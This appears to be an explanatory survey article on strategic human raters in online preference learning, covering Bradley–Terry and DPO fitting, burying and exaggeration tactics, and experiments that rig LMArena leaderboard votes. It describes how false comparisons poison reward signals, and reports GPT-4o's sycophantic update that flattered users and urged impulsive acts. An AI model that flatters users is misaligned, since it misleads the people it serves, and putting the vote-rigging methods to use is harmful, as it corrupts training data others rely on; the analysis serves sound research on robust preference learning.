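# Strategic human raters in online preference learning

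## How rater comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. A developer shows a rater (also called a labeler, annotator or worker) two responses to the same prompt. The rater picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to define with one correct answer, and most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

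Because the model follows the raters' judgements, a rater may gain from giving a false one. Someone who wants the model to favour a party, a brand or a style of writing can mark the response they think is worse as the better one, if they expect this to move the model in that direction. A strategic rater gives a false answer exactly when it serves their own goal. Online preference learning gives such a rater more opportunity, because the developer collects new comparisons in each round of training and the rater can plan ahead. How often real raters behave this way is an empirical question.

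### One round and the next

A round begins when the developer draws a batch of prompts from user traffic or from a set written by contractors. The current model generates two responses to each prompt. Researchers call the model a policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so one prompt can yield two different responses. Raters compare the two, and the developer combines their reports and uses them to update the policy. The updated policy generates the pairs for the next round. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes the same cycle formally, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that developers gather a large batch of comparisons before each update because updating a language model is expensive.

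InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is an early and well-documented example of training on rater comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's ranking can considerably affect the data. The team noted that the cycle of comparing and retraining could be repeated indefinitely, although most of their comparisons used responses from the model before any reinforcement learning.

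In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic repeated the full loop about once a week. They trained the best policy they could, collected crowdworkers' comparisons of its responses, added these to the earlier comparisons, and trained a new policy on all of them. A false comparison from the first week would therefore still affect training in the tenth.

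*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and the team trained a new model on the rankings. Conversations with that model then supplied material for the next version. The team also used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training data, so ordinary users can influence such a model without signing up as raters.

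Combining the reports is the step that matters most for a strategic rater. In the simplest method, the developer pools all comparisons and counts each one equally. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies a more elaborate method. Every rater sees every pair and reports a probability, between 0 and 1, that the first response is better. The system gives each rater a weight and takes a weighted average of the reports. A rater's share of the average is their weight divided by the sum of all weights, so with weights of 1, 1 and 2, the third rater's share is one half. Once the policy is in use, customers' experience shows which response was better, and the system adjusts the weights before the next round. A later extension, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), covers tasks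 with a checkable answer, such as whether a certain road was congested at a certain time, and uses pavement sensors to determine the correct answer.

### Fixed data and fresh data

The alternative is offline training, in which the developer collects one dataset of comparisons and trains on it without asking the raters for more. This is cheaper and lets the developer reuse public datasets. However, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that offline methods can only work with behaviour that the initial model and the dataset already cover well. For example, raters had no chance to prefer a really good answer if no pair in the dataset contained one.

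To test the value of fresh data, Bai and colleagues compared two training runs of about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only their original data. The other used an even mixture of original data, data on responses that an earlier model of rater preferences had selected, and data from the online rounds. Raters clearly preferred the policy from the mixed run. Their choices were also harder to predict in the online rounds, where the team's final preference model matched them on 67% of test pairs, compared with 74% for the original data. That probably makes dishonesty harder to spot as training goes on, because an honest rater could plausibly choose either response when the two are close.

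In offline training, the response pairs are fixed in advance, so a strategic rater's false answer can affect only the final policy. In online training, a false answer also affects which responses the next policy generates, and therefore what all the raters compare later. If the system adjusts raters' weights, a false answer also affects how much that rater's future answers count.

### From comparisons to a policy

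To get from a pile of choices to a training signal, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score r and puts the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a response with score 2 beats one with score 1 about 73% of the time, and a response with score 102 beats one with score 101 equally often.

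Nobody observes the scores, so the developer fits a reward model, a function that scores responses as a substitute for human judgement. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which selects the function r that maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w the response the rater chose and y_l the one they rejected. The sum doesn't depend on who made a comparison or why, so a false report affects the scores as much as an honest report of the same choice. Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage.

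Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known formula for the policy π that best balances a high score against drift from the reference policy π_ref. This policy is π_ref multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one, where r is the score and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The developer can therefore train the policy directly by minimising the average of −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))). A rater can influence the policy in the same way as before, because each reported choice pushes the probability of the winner y_w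 up relative to that of the loser y_l.

Research on repeated rounds does not always use human raters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, used a large reward model to supply the preference labels in its experiments. This is a reasonable way to study the training, but this kind of simulated rater has nothing to gain from a false answer.

### Honest and dishonest reports

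A misreport is a comparison or stated probability that differs from what the rater believes or prefers. For example, a rater misreports if they prefer the shorter of two summaries but mark the longer one as better. Careless and malicious raters also give false answers.

A sincere minority opinion is not a misreport. The contractors in the InstructGPT project had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues treat such variation as information, and ask whether a reward model should represent the average rater, a subgroup or each individual. But the developer sees only the report, and a dissenting answer looks the same whether or not the rater meant it. One design choice listed in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) is whether to remove annotators who give too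 many unexpected responses. A developer who does this will remove some liars and some honest dissenters, and can't tell from the answers alone how many of each.

Whether a rater's choice is honest also depends on the question. Bai and colleagues asked the raters who were probing their model for dangerous behaviour to choose the *more* harmful response, so a rater who did so was answering honestly.

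A rater may also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot from cues in the question, especially on matters of value. When the researchers filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear whether answers made up on the spot can be called truthful or false. The theory of strategic raters mostly sets this problem aside by assuming that each rater has a definite preference or belief, which they either report or don't.

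A rule for combining raters' reports is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority vote between two fixed responses is strategyproof because a false vote can only help the response that the voter likes less. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition to raters whose choices are partly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It compares the outcomes a rater can expect from answering according to their true reward function and according to a false one. Raters in this setting cannot flip individual answers after the random choices are made, because that would confuse manipulation with the correction of noise.

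Social welfare is the average, or in some proofs the sum, of the raters' true utilities from the trained policy. If one rater values the policy at 0.9 and another at 0.3, average welfare is 0.6. The definition uses true utilities even when the developer has only false reports.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rater in hindsight. If the combined forecasts have a total squared error of 30 over 100 rounds, and the best rater's forecasts have a total of 20, the regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. A learner has "no regret" when its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Computing regret requires finding out afterwards which response was right, which is possible for a question about traffic but much less clearly so for a question about tact. Measuring welfare requires only that people like some policies more than others, even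 if no response is known to be right. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What a rater may want

"Gain" in these definitions means nothing until one says what the rater is after, and researchers have given at least three answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about how much they like the resulting policy, not how the developer arrives at it. A rater's utility is the expected score of the policy's responses under that rater's own reward function.

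*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that raters want the combined opinion to be close to their own. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the combined probability determines the difference between two answers' scores, so raters in effect want the reward estimate to be close to their own. In the paper's example, one rater gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6 and everybody else gives it 0.2. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone rater reports 13/15 instead, it gets 0.6, the value that rater wanted.

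Hao and Duan assume that raters want to maximise their total weight over all the rounds. They motivate this by saying that raters want to pull the result towards their own views and need weight to do so, but in the mathematics raters maximise only the weight itself. (Kleine Buening and colleagues describe these raters as trying to influence the reward estimate, which fits the motivation better than it fits the formula.) A badly designed scheme can reward lying here too. In an example from the 2026 paper, a report within 0.2 of the outcome gets a weight of 1, a report between 0.2 and 0.5 away gets 0.5, and anything further away gets 0. A rater who believes the outcome has a 0.6 chance of being 1 can expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6, and 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more.

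Much of the apparent conflict between theorems about strategic raters comes from assuming different objectives for the rater. Suppose one rater believes the first response is better with probability 0.6, and a second rater reports 0.2. The system averages the two reports with equal weight, then cuts each rater's weight in proportion to their squared error. If the first rater wants to keep their weight, they should report 0.6, which has an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a report of 1. If they want the average to match their own opinion, they should report 1, which brings the average to 0.6. If they only want the policy to give the first response, and the policy gives whichever response has an average above 0.5, any report above 0.8 is enough. A proof that this scheme makes honesty optimal for raters who want weight is correct, but it gives no protection against raters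 who care about the estimate or the policy.

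## What is known about how raters and users behave

Experiments provide good evidence that people change what they click to shape what a recommendation algorithm shows them, and the winner of a forecasting contest has described how he chose his entries to win a prize rather than to be accurate. There is weaker evidence that people who label text act strategically. Several studies link raters' politics to their labels, but honest disagreement would produce the same pattern, and none of these studies found a rater lying to steer a model.

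### Political disagreement

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured how closely annotators' labels for social media posts about US elections followed their ideology. The labels were conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The association was strongest for speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), followed by hate speech at 0.17.

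These effects are modest and don't all run in the same direction. Annotators further to the right used the hate speech label somewhat more often. Conservatives tended to use the speculation label less, but by party, Republicans and independents had higher odds of using it. Labeling also differed by area of residence, with V between about 0.08 and 0.15. People in different areas have no obvious strategic reason to label posts differently, so gaps nearly as large as some of the political ones probably arise without any attempt at manipulation.

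*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) traces political differences among raters into the models trained on their labels. Republican, Democratic and independent raters labelled users' comments on LGBTQ+ news, including whether each comment was "hope speech" (roughly, a supportive comment). The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model on each group's labels. The models agreed with each other more than the raters did, but political differences remained. In some examples, the model tuned on Republican labels reproduced those raters' trans-exclusionary judgements. Recruiting mostly from one party can therefore change the model even if every rater is honest.

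Politics also matters in Community Notes, where users of X add context to posts and other users rate these notes as helpful or unhelpful. A note needs positive ratings from people with different political viewpoints. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares notes written by language models with notes written by people. Among left, neutral and right raters alike, the language models' notes had a higher average share of helpful ratings and a lower share of unhelpful ones. Neutral raters found human notes helpful about 78.5% of the time, and the language models' notes about ten percentage points more often. Raters evidently don't just vote for their own side, because all three groups tended to prefer the language models' notes.

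However, that study estimates raters' ideology from how they rated earlier notes. A left-leaning user who sincerely finds notes about left-wing politicians unconvincing would get the same ideology score as one who marks those notes down to keep them off the site, because their rating histories would be the same.

The two labelling studies can't separate belief from strategy either, because they record a person's politics and the label but have no independent measure of what the person thought. An experiment could do better by telling half the raters that their labels will train a widely used model and the other half that their labels won't be used for training. If the partisan gap were wider in the first group, some of those raters would probably be exaggerating. The researcher would still need to check that the first group wasn't simply taking more care, perhaps by including posts unrelated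 to politics.

### Pay, access and prizes

Hao and Duan cite research which found that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, lied on screening questions to get better-paid work. These workers claimed to have the demographic background, experience or device that a task required.

These workers lied about themselves, which is different from lying about which response is better. Someone who invents a nursing qualification to join a medical rating task may compare the responses honestly, but not very well. A sold or borrowed account would cause a similar problem, because the developer would have vetted one person but be getting answers from another. False claims could also distort research on political disagreement, which often relies on what raters say about themselves. If some workers claimed to be Republicans only to qualify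 for a study, the measured gap between the parties would probably be too small.

A clear case of someone misreporting probabilities comes from forecasting. In March Machine Learning Mania, an annual contest on the machine learning competition website Kaggle, entrants submit a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings in the US college basketball tournament. Arfa and Femiano (2015) explain in *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* that a forecast of 75% receives a penalty of 0.29 points if that team wins and 1.39 if it loses. These figures are the negative logarithms of 0.75 and 0.25, the probabilities the entrant gave to each result. An entrant who only wanted to minimize their expected penalty would report their true beliefs.

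Kaggle gives prizes only to the entrants at the top of the leaderboard, which can make it better to report a dishonest forecast. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate the problem with two forecasters who think an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The dishonest report lowers her expected accuracy but quadruples her chance of winning.

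Andrew Landgraf, the statistician who won in 2017, did something similar on a larger scale. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reports that he admitted to skewing his predictions in a field of 442 forecasters. He described his method in a Kaggle interview, reproduced in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built one model of the basketball games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times to find the pair of entries that most often put him in the top five, which won prizes.

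Landgraf estimated that his model's average forecast would have given him a 15% chance of a prize, and that the optimised pair of entries raised this to 25%. Some of the improvement probably came from having two entries, so misreporting alone probably added less than ten percentage points. "Skewing" may be a slightly strong word, because Landgraf chose the pair with the best chance of winning from forecasts that were plausible under his own model. But he still misreported, since he deliberately submitted something other than his best estimate.

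In Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, Landgraf, who worked for the company, acknowledged that luck plays a large role even with this strategy. He put his chance of finishing in the top three the following year at about 4%.

Landgraf wanted to win a prize rather than influence a combined forecast, so his case is most relevant to a labelling platform that ranks its raters and pays a bonus only to the best. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such a contest also wastes effort, because people spend time predicting their competitors when they could be working on the question.

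### Users who train their recommender

The best evidence that ordinary people plan ahead when they give feedback comes from a music experiment. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player chose songs at random, so participants' feedback did not affect what it chose during these sessions, and only the instructions differed.

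The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no information about the algorithm and asked them to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

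The instructions changed how participants behaved, which suggests that they weren't simply reacting to each song. Participants who expected personal recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. Participants who heard that likes and dislikes were important to the algorithm rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time was important.

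Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, and so could not easily guess what was being compared. They also note that participants who were told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes. The first reply is fairly convincing, but the second is less so, because an instruction about listening time could have drawn people's attention away from the buttons without any strategic thinking.

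One result fits the strategic explanation less well than the others. People who expected recommendations had more reason to act on the information about likes, so that information should have changed their behaviour more. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did, which they call surprising. They suggest that participants already had a shared idea of how such algorithms work, perhaps from other music services, and relied on it when they had something to gain.

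There is some evidence that people put in more effort when better recommendations are worth more to them. Among participants who used music recommendation services more than once a week, the prospect of recommendations led to 4.7 more likes and dislikes. Among less frequent users the increase was 1.5, although this group had only about 200 people. Age made less difference than the researchers had expected. Participants under 35 mostly responded by skipping songs faster, while older ones used the buttons more.

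However, the extra feedback may be sincere, since someone who normally doesn't bother to press "like" may start doing so when it matters. The experiment can't show whether it was sincere because the researchers had no separate measure of which songs people enjoyed.

The survey at the end contains clearer examples of misreporting. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up anyway, in order to hear similar bands. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of the same thing. Some kept several accounts, for example so that a video from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations. (This is a different reason for having many accounts from wanting to count several times in a vote.)

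In a survey by Cen and colleagues, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. This figure is quite uncertain, because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, such as liking a song just to get similar ones, which may have encouraged participants to report doing the same.

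It isn't obvious how far these results apply to people who rate language models. A listener who gives a false like expects to benefit through their own feed. A paid rater's comparison goes into a large dataset for a model that many other people will use and the rater might never use, so most raters probably have less reason to plan ahead. But a rater who gives a false answer to get more responses in a certain style is acting much like the person who liked the Blink-182 song, and may even think they are being helpful.

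### The wet bias

Researchers who study strategic experts often mention weather forecasters, who tend to overstate small chances of rain. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give the example of forecasters reporting a 5% chance as 25% because people don't like to be surprised by rain. Hao and Duan describe the same "wet bias" as a forecaster's attempt to gain more influence over a platform's final prediction. These motives are different, and the data don't establish either one.

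Roughgarden and Schrijvers take the bias from Bickel and Kim (2008). *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* compared the channel's forecasts with recorded rain and snow at 42 places in the United States over 14 months. The channel forecast a 20% chance of precipitation for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained or snowed only 5.5% of the time. The channel was therefore closer to exaggerating a 5% chance to 20% than to 25%. Its same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were accurate enough to use without correction.

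Bickel and Kim suggest that the forecasters' software may be partly responsible. The channel's meteorologists set the probability indirectly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers to match. A dry forecast could have any probability up to 29%, and the program seems to have treated all those values as nearly equivalent.

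Meteorologists rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, so those forecasts mostly reflect computer guidance. Eight days ahead, the average forecast chance of rain was 26.5%, but it rained 21.3% of the time. Seven days ahead, the forecasts were slightly too low. Computer guidance alone could evidently produce errors in either direction, so predicting too much rain isn't by itself evidence of a forecaster's motives.

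The Weather Channel has acknowledged overstating low chances of rain, and the wish to avoid angry viewers may well be part of the reason. The influence explanation is harder to believe, because the channel was publishing its own forecasts to the public, not competing for weight in a combined prediction. In a system that weights forecasters by their squared error, overstating the chance of rain would have reduced its influence. When the true chance of rain is 5.5%, an honest forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.052, and a forecast of 20% has one of about 0.073.

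### User ratings in deployed models

Ordinary users' ratings have been used to train deployed language models. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal, or source of scores for reinforcement learning, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

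OpenAI believes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, and that this probably amplified the problem. Together, the changes in the update weakened the influence of the company's main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data may not be the only cause, because the same update also changed how the company incorporated memory and more recent data. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the incident, also mentions thumbs ratings as one of the inputs OpenAI uses to teach its models to apply its guidelines.

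None of this shows that users were trying to steer the model. OpenAI doesn't describe any organised or deliberate effort, and people who give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may simply like it. But if sincere ratings can help change a model's personality, insincere ones could too, provided enough of them push in the same direction.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used the model. The results seemed good, so OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A test that relies on user approval is not well suited to finding a fault that user approval helped to cause. Deliberate manipulation could be hard to notice for the same reason. If a large group of users always praised one sort of answer, they could raise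 its score during training and then make the resulting model look popular in the test.

Users also supply direct comparisons, as when ChatGPT occasionally shows someone two responses to their question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no particular incentive to choose carefully. The usual checks on paid raters are also difficult to apply, because a company can't slip in questions with known answers when users ask the questions.

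Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's responses more often than careless users, who choose more or less at random. If p is the chance that people in general prefer the stronger model's response, then a given user picks it with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where η measures how attentive the user is, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who always pays attention. The company estimates η from each user's past choices and trains only on the answers of attentive users.

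Cai and Li designed this to address carelessness, and it could work well for that, but a strategic user could evade it quite easily. Suppose p is 0.7 and a user answers honestly except on one topic, which accounts for a tenth of their comparisons. On that topic they always pick the response they think is worse. They will choose the stronger model's response 66% of the time overall, which corresponds to an η of 0.8. The company would probably classify this user as attentive and train on all their answers, including the false ones.

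## When a false comparison pays

A false answer is useful to a rater only if it moves the model in a direction they like. It often does under the simplest training method, which pools all the comparisons and fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to them. A rater who wants response A to come first sometimes helps it most by lying about how B compares with C, rather than about A itself.

### How one answer moves the scores

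The developer fits the scores by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. The slope of one term with respect to the winner's score is 1 − σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), the probability that the current scores give to the opposite result. The slope for the loser's score is the negative of this. Each comparison therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by equal amounts, and an unexpected result moves them more than an expected one. If the scores give A a 90% chance against B, the slope for A's score is 0.1 when the rater answers "A" and −0.9 when the rater answers "B".

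A rater who lies by switching from one of those answers to the other changes the push on A by exactly 1, from +0.1 to −0.9. This holds whatever the current scores are, but the resulting change in the scores depends on how often A has won. Suppose A and B are the only responses and raters have compared them 100 times. If A won 50 times, changing one answer moves the gap between their scores by 0.04. If A won 90 times, it moves the gap by 0.11, because when one response usually wins, the gap has to change more to move the predicted probability by one percentage point.

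The scores settle when the pushes on each response cancel out. At that point, the number of comparisons that each response should win according to its score equals the number it actually won. This is why an answer about B and C can change the standing of A. Suppose raters compare each pair among A, B and C 100 times and every pair splits evenly, so that all three scores are equal. Then some raters change 20 of their answers on the B–C pair from B to C. Nobody has changed an answer about A, and A and B are still level when compared directly. But B now has only 80 wins in 200 comparisons, and the fit can match that record only by lowering B's score relative to both of the others. The new scores give A a 57% chance of beating B. (They also give C a 57% chance of beating A, so this helps only a rater who isn't worried about C.)

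*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal proof that once the data link enough pairs of options, a new vote between any two can affect the ranking of a third.

### Burying a rival

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. In terms of comparisons, an option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other options.

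The result follows because the fit matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins. If all pairs come up equally often, an option with a higher score is predicted to win more comparisons than one with a lower score. The fit must therefore give higher scores to the options that won more.

Voting theorists have known for a long time that people can gain by misreporting in a Borda election. One of the proofs by Siththaranjan and colleagues contains a set of preferences that shows how. Scaled to ten raters, it looks like this:

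| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If everyone compares all three pairs honestly, B wins 13 comparisons, A wins 12 and C wins 5. The pooled fit ranks B first even though six of the ten raters like A best. If one of those six falsely says C is better than B, B loses a win and ties with A at 12. If a second A supporter does the same, A leads 12 to 11.

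This tactic is called burying, because the rater ranks a strong rival below an option they like even less. It works because A's supporters have no other way to express how much they want A to win. Each can say only once that A is better than B, so their answer to the B–C comparison is the only other one that can hurt B.

Burying doesn't always harm the group. In the example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the six A supporters value A at 10 and B at 3. The other four value A at 0, and three of them value B at 3 and one values it at 1. The average utility is 6 for A and 2.8 for B, so two false answers would more than double it. The researchers chose these numbers to show that the Borda count can pick the wrong option even when the majority and the average utility agree on the right one. But the example also means that a proof that a method can be manipulated doesn't prove that manipulation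 makes its results worse.

The equivalence with the Borda count assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of options, and scores that can take any value. A penalty on large scores doesn't affect the equivalence. In a small synthetic experiment where the options were numbers between 0 and 1, the learned scores agreed closely with the Borda count and departed from the average utility.

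Real preference learning doesn't meet these conditions exactly. The current policy generates the pairs, so some kinds of response appear much more often than others, and a response's score depends partly on which others it was compared with. The reward model is also a neural network, which tends to give similar responses similar scores, so a false answer about one response can affect the scores of similar ones. The scores may therefore not follow the exact Borda ordering, but raters probably still have an incentive to misreport, because the scores still depend on one another. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat the Borda result as one case of a wider pattern, in which choosing a loss function also means choosing a voting rule, even if the developer doesn't intend to.

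### Exaggerating a preference

Burying involves ranking two options in the wrong order. A rater can also gain by getting the order right but exaggerating the difference. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two responses, a and b. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2), and b has features (3/4, 0). A rater's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with weights called parameters. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, so their true parameters are (1, 0). Rater 2 cares only about the second, so theirs are (0, 1).

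The developer in this example learns each rater's parameters separately from that rater's comparisons, then chooses the response with the highest total utility. The developer has enough data to learn the reported parameters perfectly. Rater 1 answers as though their parameters were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the feature that rater 2 values.

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
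| Rater 2's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1's reported utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total that the developer sees | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The developer chooses a when the reports are honest and b when one is false. Rater 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while rater 2's drops to 0. Unlike in the burying example, total utility falls, from 1 to 3/4.

Rater 1 submits only comparisons, so they lie by choosing b more often than they honestly would. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a true utility gap of 1/4 chooses b about 56% of the time, and one with a gap of 3/4 chooses it about 68% of the time. The same lie would work on a simple pooled fit. If the two raters answer equally often, b wins about 47% of the comparisons when both are honest and about 53% when rater 1 exaggerates.

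Kleine Buening and colleagues then show how bad the result can get, using a feature that no rater values. Suppose ten of eleven raters each get a utility of about 0.1 from response a and nothing from response b. The eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Response b also has a large amount of the feature no rater values, such as decorative formatting. If every rater reports honestly, the developer chooses a, for a total utility of about 1.

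The eleventh rater now answers as if they loved decorative formatting and cared about nothing else. The method limits how strong a preference any one rater can report, but in this example the limit is high enough to let the eleventh rater claim slightly more utility from b than the other ten together get from a. The developer therefore chooses b. The eleventh rater gains 0.01, while the group's total utility falls from about 1 to 0.01, a loss of 99%. The loss approaches 100% as that rater's true interest in b approaches zero.

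This worst case depends on the honest raters having weak preferences. If each of the ten got a utility of 1 from response a, they would outweigh the eleventh rater's strongest possible claim by ten to one. A pooled fit also limits one rater's influence, because it counts answers without estimating each rater's strength of feeling, but it offers little protection when everyone else is nearly indifferent. In the eleven-rater example, a would stay just ahead, with 50.2% of the comparisons, if the eleventh rater's answers followed the false parameters. If that rater instead chose b every time, a's share would fall to about 48% and b would lead.

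The same researchers find that a method designed to protect the worst-off rater is also open to misreporting, and that methods that rule out misreporting can greatly reduce welfare. All their results concern offline training.

### Tests on public leaderboards

The best experimental evidence on how easily false comparisons move a Bradley–Terry fit comes from leaderboards. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score.

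A leaderboard fits Bradley–Terry scores to whole models, nobody updates a policy between votes, and the manipulator wants to raise one model's rank. These experiments can therefore show how far false votes move the scores, but not how a policy trained on those scores would behave. The researchers also ran them on copies of old voting data rather than on the live sites.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. For each model in turn, they added as many as 10,000 votes chosen to raise its rank, including votes on pairs that didn't involve it. The most successful model rose 20 places, and 23 models rose more than ten. A second method, which needs less computation because it doesn't recalculate the scores after each vote, raised models by at most 15 places. But it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight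 for the first method.

Small gains were much easier. A fairly large share of the models could each rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes, or under 2% of the total. But ranks can exaggerate the effect of false votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of a model's rise under strategic voting was the number of models with scores just above its own. When scores are close together, a small change can lift a model past several others. A small change in a reward model's scores might make much less difference to a policy.

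The number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. When the researchers varied the data from a quarter to twice its original size, false votes equal to about 10% of the total had much the same effect throughout. This isn't surprising, because they made the larger datasets by resampling existing votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. If the pattern holds at that scale, 2% would be 100,000 votes, far more than one person could cast by hand.

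A paid rater may have more influence than a leaderboard voter. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had divided the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the comparisons, which is more than the share that moved many leaderboard models by two or three places. This doesn't mean one contractor could have noticeably changed InstructGPT, but the share of the data that comes from one person clearly matters more than the size of the dataset.

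Experiments by Min and colleagues confirm that much of a target model's rise in rank comes from votes on other models. Their data contained about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. With 20,000 added votes, a strategy that used only comparisons involving the target raised it by about four places on average, while strategies that used every comparison raised it by about ten. In one test, the target rose five or six places even though the simulation never showed it. A few hundred false votes sometimes changed a model's rank. Models near the top were harder to move. Across a second set of 22 targets, many of them highly ranked, the average gain was only about two places.

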